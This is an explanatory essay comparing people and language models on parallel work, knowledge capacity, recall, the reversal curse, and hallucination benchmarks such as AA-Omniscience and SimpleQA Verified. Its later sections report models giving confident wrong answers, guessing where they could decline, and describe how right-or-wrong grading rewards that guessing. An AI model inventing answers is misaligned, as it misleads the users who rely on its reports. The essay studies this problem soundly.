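On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a far larger team effort. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, they worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years at a full-time job. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

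One agent noticed an array of repeated DNA next to an enzyme. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic compares the pattern to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, and says that scientists gave the agents only high-level direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes that Anthropic was first, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He says the finding matches research his team had shared with Claude. Anthropic denies having learned of the finding from his conversations.

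A database search is easy to divide among agents because they can examine different candidates without waiting for each other. Working out what an enzyme does is harder to divide, since it takes laboratory experiments that more copies of a model can't speed up. This enzyme's function was still unknown when Anthropic announced it. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is what the cluster does. If the search took half of a project's time, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 2, even with 950 agents.

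### Whether a team counts as one system

Someone who sends one request and gets one answer has dealt with a single system, whatever happened inside it. Under Burnell and colleagues' rule of testing whole systems, that system would therefore get credit for everything its copies did at the same time. The copies have the same weights, so they are more alike than any two people, and Burnell and colleagues note that the human brain is modular too.

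But Kim and colleagues define a single agent as having one "reasoning locus", a single sequential loop run by one instance of a model, whereas a team has many. Each copy can work on one task in its own context, so the team's success doesn't show that a model can handle two tasks at once, any more than isolated requests on one server do. The team's failures, such as unread messages and safety checks that nobody makes, are problems of organisations, which also suggests that a team is more like a company with several busy departments than one person multitasking.

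The case against counting a team's output as multitasking is stronger when the comparison is with one person. That output measures how much work a system can do at once, and the fair human baseline is a team of people with the same time and information. The coordinator is a better candidate for multitasking, because it has to keep track of reports on every part of the job in a single context. A dual-task experiment could compare how well it handles one copy's report alone with how well it handles the same report among twenty others.

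## How much knowledge a brain and a model can hold

The 1951 list included storing very large amounts of information for long periods among people's strengths. Whether it still is one depends on whether we count what people remember or what their brains could hold. By one estimate, a language model with a trillion weights has room for about 2,000 times as much factual information as a person remembers over a lifetime. But the connections in a human brain could in principle hold a few hundred times more than the model.

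### Bits of knowledge

A fact that picks out one of *n* equally likely answers carries log₂ *n* bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to count the information in biographies of invented people. A program drew each person's details at random from fixed lists, so the length of each list determines how many bits a detail drawn from it carries.

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
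|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | **47.59** |

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of biography and also puts the total at about 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

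Bits measure how hard a fact is to guess, not how much it matters. A stranger's nine-digit passport number holds about 30 bits, while the answer to whether a mushroom is poisonous holds at most one. A person or a model could therefore store many bits and know little that is useful. Capacity is also only an upper limit on usable knowledge, since a stored fact doesn't help if it can't be recalled when needed.

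### What people remember

In *How Much do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used rates of learning and forgetting to estimate that human memory contains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. He corrected for lucky or intelligent guesses by comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material.

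Landauer measured how fast people store information by dividing the bits they retained by the time they spent studying. For example, if people who have studied a picture can always pick it out from a pair, while everyone else is right half the time, those who studied it have retained one bit. He got about two bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 3 billion bits in 70 years, before any forgetting.

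Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The title of Landauer's follow-up paper (1988), *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, indicates that the figure should not be read as a measure of what the brain could do.

### What synapses could hold

The other approach starts from the brain's synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Larger synapses are generally stronger. If the brain can set a synapse to any of *n* distinguishable strengths, the synapse can hold log₂ *n* bits.

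To find *n*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues needed to know how precisely the brain sets these strengths (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, 2015). They used electron microscope images to examine a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. In a few places, a fibre from one cell formed two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses had experienced the same signals, so any difference in size between them showed how imprecise the process was.

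Across 17 pairs of synapses from three animals, sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8%, whereas the largest synapses in the tissue had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. That range fits about 26 distinguishable sizes, each about 17% larger than the last, if an ideal observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Each synapse could therefore hold log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of standard hardly matters. The small number of pairs and the use of rats matter more.

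If a human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses like these, they could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. Merkle puts the number of synapses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, so the total is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, also notes that published counts vary widely.

The synapse figure is about 470,000 times Landauer's. To fill that much space in 70 years, a person would have to store more than 200,000 bits every second, but Landauer's data suggest a rate of about two. The figures differ mainly because Landauer measured what people could retrieve from memory, while Bartol and colleagues measured how many states a synapse could be in. Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant and that not every synapse need contribute to memory. Many synapses are used for seeing, moving and speaking, and Landauer's tests covered little of that.

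*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an observer who could inspect every synapse could read out all the bits, but the brain has to recover them through the activity of its cells, and some may be unrecoverable. On the other hand, 4.7 bits covers only a synapse's strength, and its location can carry information too. If a new synapse could grow in any of 1,000 places, the choice of place would add about 10 bits.

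### Measuring a model with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with up to 20 million people in a set. Because the people were invented and their details were random, a model could not work out a birth date or find it in other training data. In most experiments, the researchers reworded the biographies each time they appeared in training, using 50 sentence templates for each detail, so that the model had to learn the facts rather than one fixed text.

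After training each model, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the minimum number of bits it would need to store to predict the details as accurately as it did, then divided this by its number of weights, or parameters. Across many sizes and designs, well-trained models reached about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the details of 10 million of these people, not counting their names, takes about 240 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

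Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits, and with 100 exposures they reached about 1 bit. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through much of the web might include a famous fact a million times and an obscure one only once or twice.

Junk in the training text also reduces a model's capacity for useful facts. When seven-eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A web address such as Wikipedia's could serve as this marker in real training data.

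### Measuring a model with random text

Another way to prevent a model from guessing is to train it on text with no pattern. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048. Each token therefore holds 11 bits, and each sequence holds 704. Before training, a model gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 2,048. If training raises that to 1 in 2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has memorised 10 of the token's 11 bits.

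As Morris and colleagues increased the number of sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The true limit could be higher, because training may not find the best possible weights. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so greater precision adds little capacity.

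Once models were trained on more ordinary text than they could memorise, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model at capacity has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns.

### Later estimates

Other researchers have found higher and lower figures. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports 2.9 bits per parameter for small models that learned a random table of numbers. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for small models that learned random labels.

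The newest estimate is close to the first. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the smallest model that could learn them all. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. Their main finding is that most parts of the model barely need to grow as the number of facts increases. The exception is the embedding table, which holds a row of weights for each entity. In the largest test, 49,920 facts (about 700,000 bits) fitted into some 321,000 parameters, or about 2.2 bits per parameter, and 99% of those parameters were in the embedding table.

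| Source | What the models learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) | A random table of numbers | 2.9 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0–2.2 |

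Two bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable working figure for well-trained models, but it is not fixed. Both studies that used facts about named entities produced this figure, even though one allowed 40 times as many exposures as the other. All these experiments used artificial data, and most used models far smaller than commercial ones.

Tests of real models support a close link between size and factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by roughly the same amount. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved greatly at reasoning. A model can learn a general method in place of many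 worked examples, but it has to store facts such as the year a particular bridge opened, which it can't derive.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, but the unused weights still store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model lost only about a quarter of its capacity while using 8.8% of its parameters at a time. In Li's results, total size predicted knowledge better than the number of weights in use.

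### A trillion parameters and a brain

A trillion parameters at 2 bits each hold 2 × 10¹² bits. The comparison with a person depends on which human figure we use. The last row of the table counts possible states for both the person and the model, assuming 16 bits per model weight.

| What is compared | Model | Person | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts a model can store and facts a person remembers | 2 × 10¹² bits | 10⁹ bits | Model, 2,000 times |
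| Facts a model can store and possible states of synapses | 2 × 10¹² bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits | Brain, 235 times |
| Possible states of weights and of synapses | 1.6 × 10¹³ bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits | Brain, about 30 times |

The first comparison supports the claim that a large model has room for far more facts than any one person remembers. Even if Landauer's figure is ten times too low and the model reaches only 1 bit per parameter, the model still holds 100 times as much. But the model's figure is a maximum from experiments on clean, repetitive data, while Landauer's is an estimate of what people retain from ordinary life. A real model also uses some of its weights for grammar and reasoning, and others may store trivia.

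The second comparison is weaker because it compares the information that can be retrieved from a model with the information that synapses could store. Together with the last row, it suggests only that the brain can physically store more information than a trillion-parameter model, not that people know more than models. If the brain had 10¹³ synapses instead of 10¹⁴, its capacity would be only about 3 times the model's.

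None of the three rows shows how much study or training the learning took. The people in Landauer's experiments retained about two bits for each second of study, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of repetitions to use their full capacity.

### How facts get into the weights

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and processes it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Researchers often describe this block as a memory made of keys, which are patterns of numbers, and values. When a token's list matches a key, the block adds the corresponding value to the list, which makes some next tokens more probable.

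By the last word of the text "Tom Cruise's mother is", attention may have combined "Tom Cruise" and "mother" in one list of numbers. A key that matches this combination can add a value that favours "Mary", the first word of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name. In a real model, many keys probably each contribute a little. Li cites earlier research that traced individual facts to particular units in these blocks and edited them.

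Training builds up these entries a little each time the fact appears in the text. It also adjusts many of the same weights for other text, which may be one reason a fact needs so many exposures.

Attention weights can hold facts, as feed-forward blocks do. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward blocks, models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded each weight to 8 bits after training, and the models kept their full capacity. At 2 bits of knowledge per 8-bit weight, facts take up a quarter of the available space, which leaves little room to store each fact in its own place.

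### Facts learned in one direction

A key that matches "Tom Cruise's mother" doesn't help with the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model was right 96.7% of the time when questions gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when they gave the name and asked for the description. When training had given the name first and the question gave the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

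Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of real celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they reversed the questions it had answered correctly, giving the parent and asking for the child, it named the child only 33% of the time. The model could reverse a fact that was in its context window, so the problem was with facts stored in its weights, not with the parent-child relation itself.

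The failure results from standard training, which makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more probable after "Tom Cruise's mother is" but doesn't make "Tom Cruise" more probable after his mother's name unless some text has them in that order. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved results by also training on text in reverse order, while keeping the words within names in their original order. They argue that trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both orders.

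*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) confirms the cause with experiments in which showing a model both orders during training largely removed the failure. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid test has to reverse the relation as well as swap the names. The reverse of "Mary is Tom's mother" is "Tom is Mary's son", not "Tom is Mary's mother".

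Even a model that answers in both directions may have stored the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which sometimes meant predicting the first name from the second. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to between 17% and 100%, depending on the data and method. When the first name was never hidden, accuracy fell back to zero. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and no simple common step led from one to the other. This suggests that the models stored two separate entries, although the models were small and the tests could have missed a more complicated link.

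A small model that has seen a fact in only one order still fails almost completely when asked for it in reverse, as in 2023, but the largest models do much better on well-known facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order, and 74% when the order was reversed. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

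Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models chose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the connection in both directions and have trouble only with recall. But a list also lets a model use the original direction. If "Oasis" is an option, the model can check whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, which is easier than recalling the band from the club.

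## Recalling facts and recognising what one does not know

On one hard test of facts, the best language model in late 2026 answered 79% of the questions correctly from memory and about 12% incorrectly. A year earlier, on a slightly different version of the test, no model got more than 39% right, and only 3 of 36 gave more right answers than wrong ones. Some models now decline almost every question they can't answer, while others still guess at more than half of them.

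### Stored, recalled or invented

Suppose someone asks a model what year a certain bridge opened. The model's weights may not contain the year, or the model may fail to recall it when asked this way, as happens with many facts when a question reverses the order in which they were learned. In both cases the model can usefully say that it doesn't know. If it gives a plausible but false answer instead, researchers call that answer a hallucination.

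An evaluator can check whether a model has stored a fact by asking about it in several ways, including with a list of possible answers. A single question without a list tests recall. To test whether the model recognises what it does not know, the evaluator has to let it decline to answer and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The best-known tests include only one version of each question, so when a model misses one, it could have failed to store the fact or failed to recall it. The tests differ mainly in how they treat a model that declines to answer.

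### Four tests of knowledge

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one right answer each. GPT-4o got fewer than half right. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues found that some reference answers were wrong and that 119 questions were about when towns in Colombia were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, balanced the topics, and dropped questions that three leading models all answered correctly. One remaining question is which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree.

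The main score on SimpleQA Verified, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. If *c* is the share correct and *a* the share attempted, then F1 = 2*c* / (1 + *a*). A refusal lowers the score less than an error does, but guessing still raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 55.6%, would therefore gain on average by answering any question it had more than a 28% chance of getting right.

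*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of four tests from Google DeepMind. The closed-book test, which allows no outside sources, has 2,104 questions about things that many users look up, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer is in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly use for training, so a model that misses a question has probably seen the answer. The group kept only questions that five open models all got wrong. The main score is the share of questions answered correctly, so declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer.

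The stricter test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 professional topics, from law to software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The answer to one is the heating value of coke made from coal. Models get no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal scores zero. The group also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right.

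Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Many of the questions require reasoning as well as knowledge, so it measures recall less directly than the other three tests.

| Test | Main score | What a refusal is worth |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | F1 | More than an error |
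| FACTS, closed-book part | Share correct | Same as an error |
| AA-Omniscience | Right answers minus wrong ones | One point more than an error |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Share correct | Same as an error |

None of the four has a human baseline. People wrote or checked many of the questions, but that doesn't show how a sample of adults would do from memory. The adults would surely get very few right, since hardly anyone knows about subjects as different as television harmonica players and the heating value of coke. A more interesting measure would be how often they admitted that they didn't know.

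### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 with 55.3% correct. Gemini 3 Pro led the closed-book part of FACTS that December with 76.4%. Both models are several releases old, and AA-Omniscience gives a better picture of 2026. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate.

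| AA-Omniscience result | Right | Wrong | Net score | Wrong, as a share of questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, earlier in 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, later in 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 of the test | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

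The last row comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions do not explain Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1. Memorised test questions don't seem to explain it either, because scores across 86 models were almost identical on the published and secret questions.

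GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time of its test, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because it guessed so often. By contrast, two Gemini 4 models had a hallucination rate of only 4% on the new version. Neither was among the top three by net score, so at that rate each can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If the penalty for each error were three points instead of one and no model changed its answers, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. Under the same penalty, a model with Gemini 4's hallucination rate could match that score with only about half the questions right.

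A low hallucination rate means little unless the model's accuracy is also known. On the older version, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can hold few of these facts, so it must have declined nearly every question.

Artificial Analysis measured scores of 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points on this test in one year. Some of that gain could come from better reasoning rather than more knowledge.

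### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model is 20% sure of an answer. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining to answer earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring is why hallucinations have persisted. In their example, a model that always guesses when unsure outscores one that has the same knowledge but declines, so developers who work to raise benchmark scores will tend to produce models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

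Two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini, correctly answered 23% and 17.3% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 73.5% of the questions, about three times as many as GPT-5 Mini, which declined to answer 59.6%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

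*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for declining to answer, only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty for an error is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) Some national exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

Applying the rule to the 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified changes the ranking.

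| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | −50.5 | −197.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | −5.8 | −52.0 |

With the larger penalty, Claude Opus 4 comes first, but all five models would have scored higher by declining every question. The comparison is a little unfair because their instructions didn't mention a penalty. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. A single model can then do best at every level of caution by adjusting its behaviour, and developers don't have to guess how cautious the graders want it to be.

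### Where the false answers come from

Grading can only encourage guessing that a model already does. Kalai and colleagues trace this guessing to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned, but it has learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

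The group also derives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then after this first stage of training a model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning resembles a method for estimating how many species a birdwatcher has yet to see. If a fifth of the sightings so far were of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the text indicates how many are missing from it. The result assumes that the model matches the statistics of its training text reasonably well, and later training can change that.

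A more pessimistic account holds that hallucination can never be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements. A model therefore doesn't have to invent answers just because it can't know everything. The two positions are compatible if Xu's proof counts "I don't know" as a failure to match the truth.

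Another reply is that benchmarks are only part of the incentive to guess. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing but adds that this training can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, changing the benchmarks would not remove all of the incentive.

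The remedy also needs a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which suggests they have some usable information about their own uncertainty. Calibration is harder on open questions, because a right answer can take many forms.

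### Tests of the remedy

AA-Omniscience partly tests the proposal, since losing one point for an error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Its instructions warn models that declining is better than being wrong, but GPT-5.5 still gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. A warning in the instructions is therefore not enough for every model. Later results are better, but they don't show that the scoring caused the improvement, because the models also changed in many other ways.

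A proper experiment would train two copies of a model in the same way except for how the training rewards wrong answers and refusals. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues did something close to this by training models to state a confidence with each answer. They reduced the reward by the square of the gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so a wrong answer would lose 0.81 points if the model was 90% confident and 0.04 if it was 20% confident. Calibration improved without a loss of accuracy. This supports the idea that rewards shape overconfidence. However, stating a low confidence is different from declining to answer, and Damani's group changed the training rather than the public benchmarks.

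Penalties for wrong answers can give a useless model a high rank. In November 2025, a model that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would have ranked fourth of 36. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date that is wrong by a day counts the same as one that is wrong by a century, and a model can express doubt in other ways, such as leaving out a detail or asking a question.

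### How people judge what they know

People can often tell whether they know something before they can recall it. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer one, they said whether they felt they knew the answer anyway, then tried to pick it from a list. They picked the right answer about three-quarters of the time when they had this feeling of knowing, but less than half the time when they didn't.

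A model has some information about its own uncertainty, which helps it judge multiple-choice answers. This is the closest it comes to a person's sense of what they do not know, but it leads less reliably to a refusal. A person asked for a stranger's birthday will normally say at once that they have no idea, whereas DeepSeek-V3 named a date each time.

People do invent memories in other circumstances. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", leaving out an obvious related word such as "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second, and many were sure they had heard it. Like a model's false answer, the missing word was plausible and close to things the person had really met. But the whole list suggested that particular word, while nothing in a model's training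 suggests one particular wrong birthday, which is perhaps why DeepSeek-V3's answers kept changing.

People are often overconfident as well. In experiments from the 1970s, people were wrong about roughly a fifth of the answers they called certain. These experiments didn't test people and models on the same questions, so they can't show which is better calibrated. A fair standard for machines should still allow some confident mistakes, because people make them too.

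### Fluency and precision in the AGI score

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues measures fluency and precision in retrieval separately, because a system may produce ideas quickly and still get its facts wrong. GPT-5 scored 4 points out of 10 for retrieval, all of them for fluency.

Fluency has six parts worth one point each. Hendrycks and colleagues ask a system, for example, to list uses for a pencil, find words that rhyme with "tone", or suggest ways to get a reluctant child to school, usually within 60 seconds. A system earns a point if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. The other parts include naming objects in a slideshow and sketching designs. These two are probably the parts GPT-5 failed, because GPT-4, which the group counted as unable to process images, had the same fluency score.

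To earn the four precision points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA without tools. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 43.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, far above that limit. There is no partial credit, so cutting errors from 44% to 6% would earn no points. A system that declined every question would pass, but it would lose points in general knowledge, which the AGI score measures separately.

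The two Gemini 4 models' 4% rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that some current systems could earn the precision points, although the questions are different.

### Looking things up

Haas and colleagues found that models with web search and other tools get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified. The FACTS suite has a harder search test with 1,884 questions. Many take several steps to answer, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine and removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without one.

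| Model, December 2025 | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | With search: right | With search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% |

The two halves of the table use different questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of search. But Claude Opus 4.5 recalled less than half as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and still outscored it when both used a search engine, so a model with poor recall isn't necessarily poor at finding information.

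Search also seems to help models recognise what they don't know. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 declined 20% when working from memory and 63% when it could search. The other three models in the table also declined a larger share of the questions they failed to answer correctly when they could search. A fruitless search gives a model clear evidence that the answer is missing, which it doesn't get when working from memory.

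Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, however. Kalai and colleagues note that if a search finds nothing and the grader gives no credit for declining to answer, guessing still has the higher expected score. Search also doesn't help with mistakes about the question itself. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, and finding it requires only the letters in the question.

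Someone who knows nothing about a subject may also search badly. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model must understand the context and acronyms in a request to choose good search terms. People have the same trouble. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, experts with doctorates scored 65%, according to Artificial Analysis, while skilled people from other fields scored only 34% even with web access. The questions also require reasoning, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

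Search removes the weakness if the evaluator is testing the whole system, but hides it if the evaluator is testing the model's own memory. The same is true of an agent's notes file. Hendrycks and colleagues, who turn search off for their test, add that search also hides a second gap, the lack of a memory that grows with experience. A search engine can find the date a bridge opened, but it can't find what a user and a model agreed last week unless the agreement was saved.

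## Learning something new and keeping it

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything an AI system keeps from one conversation to the next has to be stored elsewhere, usually as text. In 2026 tests, agents that kept such records started new tasks faster than agents without them, but their final results were often no better. In one card game, three leading models failed to improve over 30 attempts even though they could take notes.

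### Why GPT-5 scored zero

Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term storage by presenting material in one session and asking about it in a new one, so the model can't read the answer in its context window. Evaluators also disable external tools such as web search. In most of the examples, the model has 48 hours' worth of other experience between the two sessions, and in some it has a week's worth.

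| Type of memory | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Associative: names, faces, voices | 2 | Name a person on hearing their voice |
| Associative: preferences | 1 | Keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder |
| Associative: procedures | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher taught earlier |
| Meaningful: stories | 1 | Explain the plot of a new 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful: films | 1 | Explain a character's motives |
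| Meaningful: events | 1 | Say which of two subjects the user raised first |
| Verbatim: short sequences | 1 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick |
| Verbatim: sets | 1 | List 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy |
| Verbatim: designs | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram |

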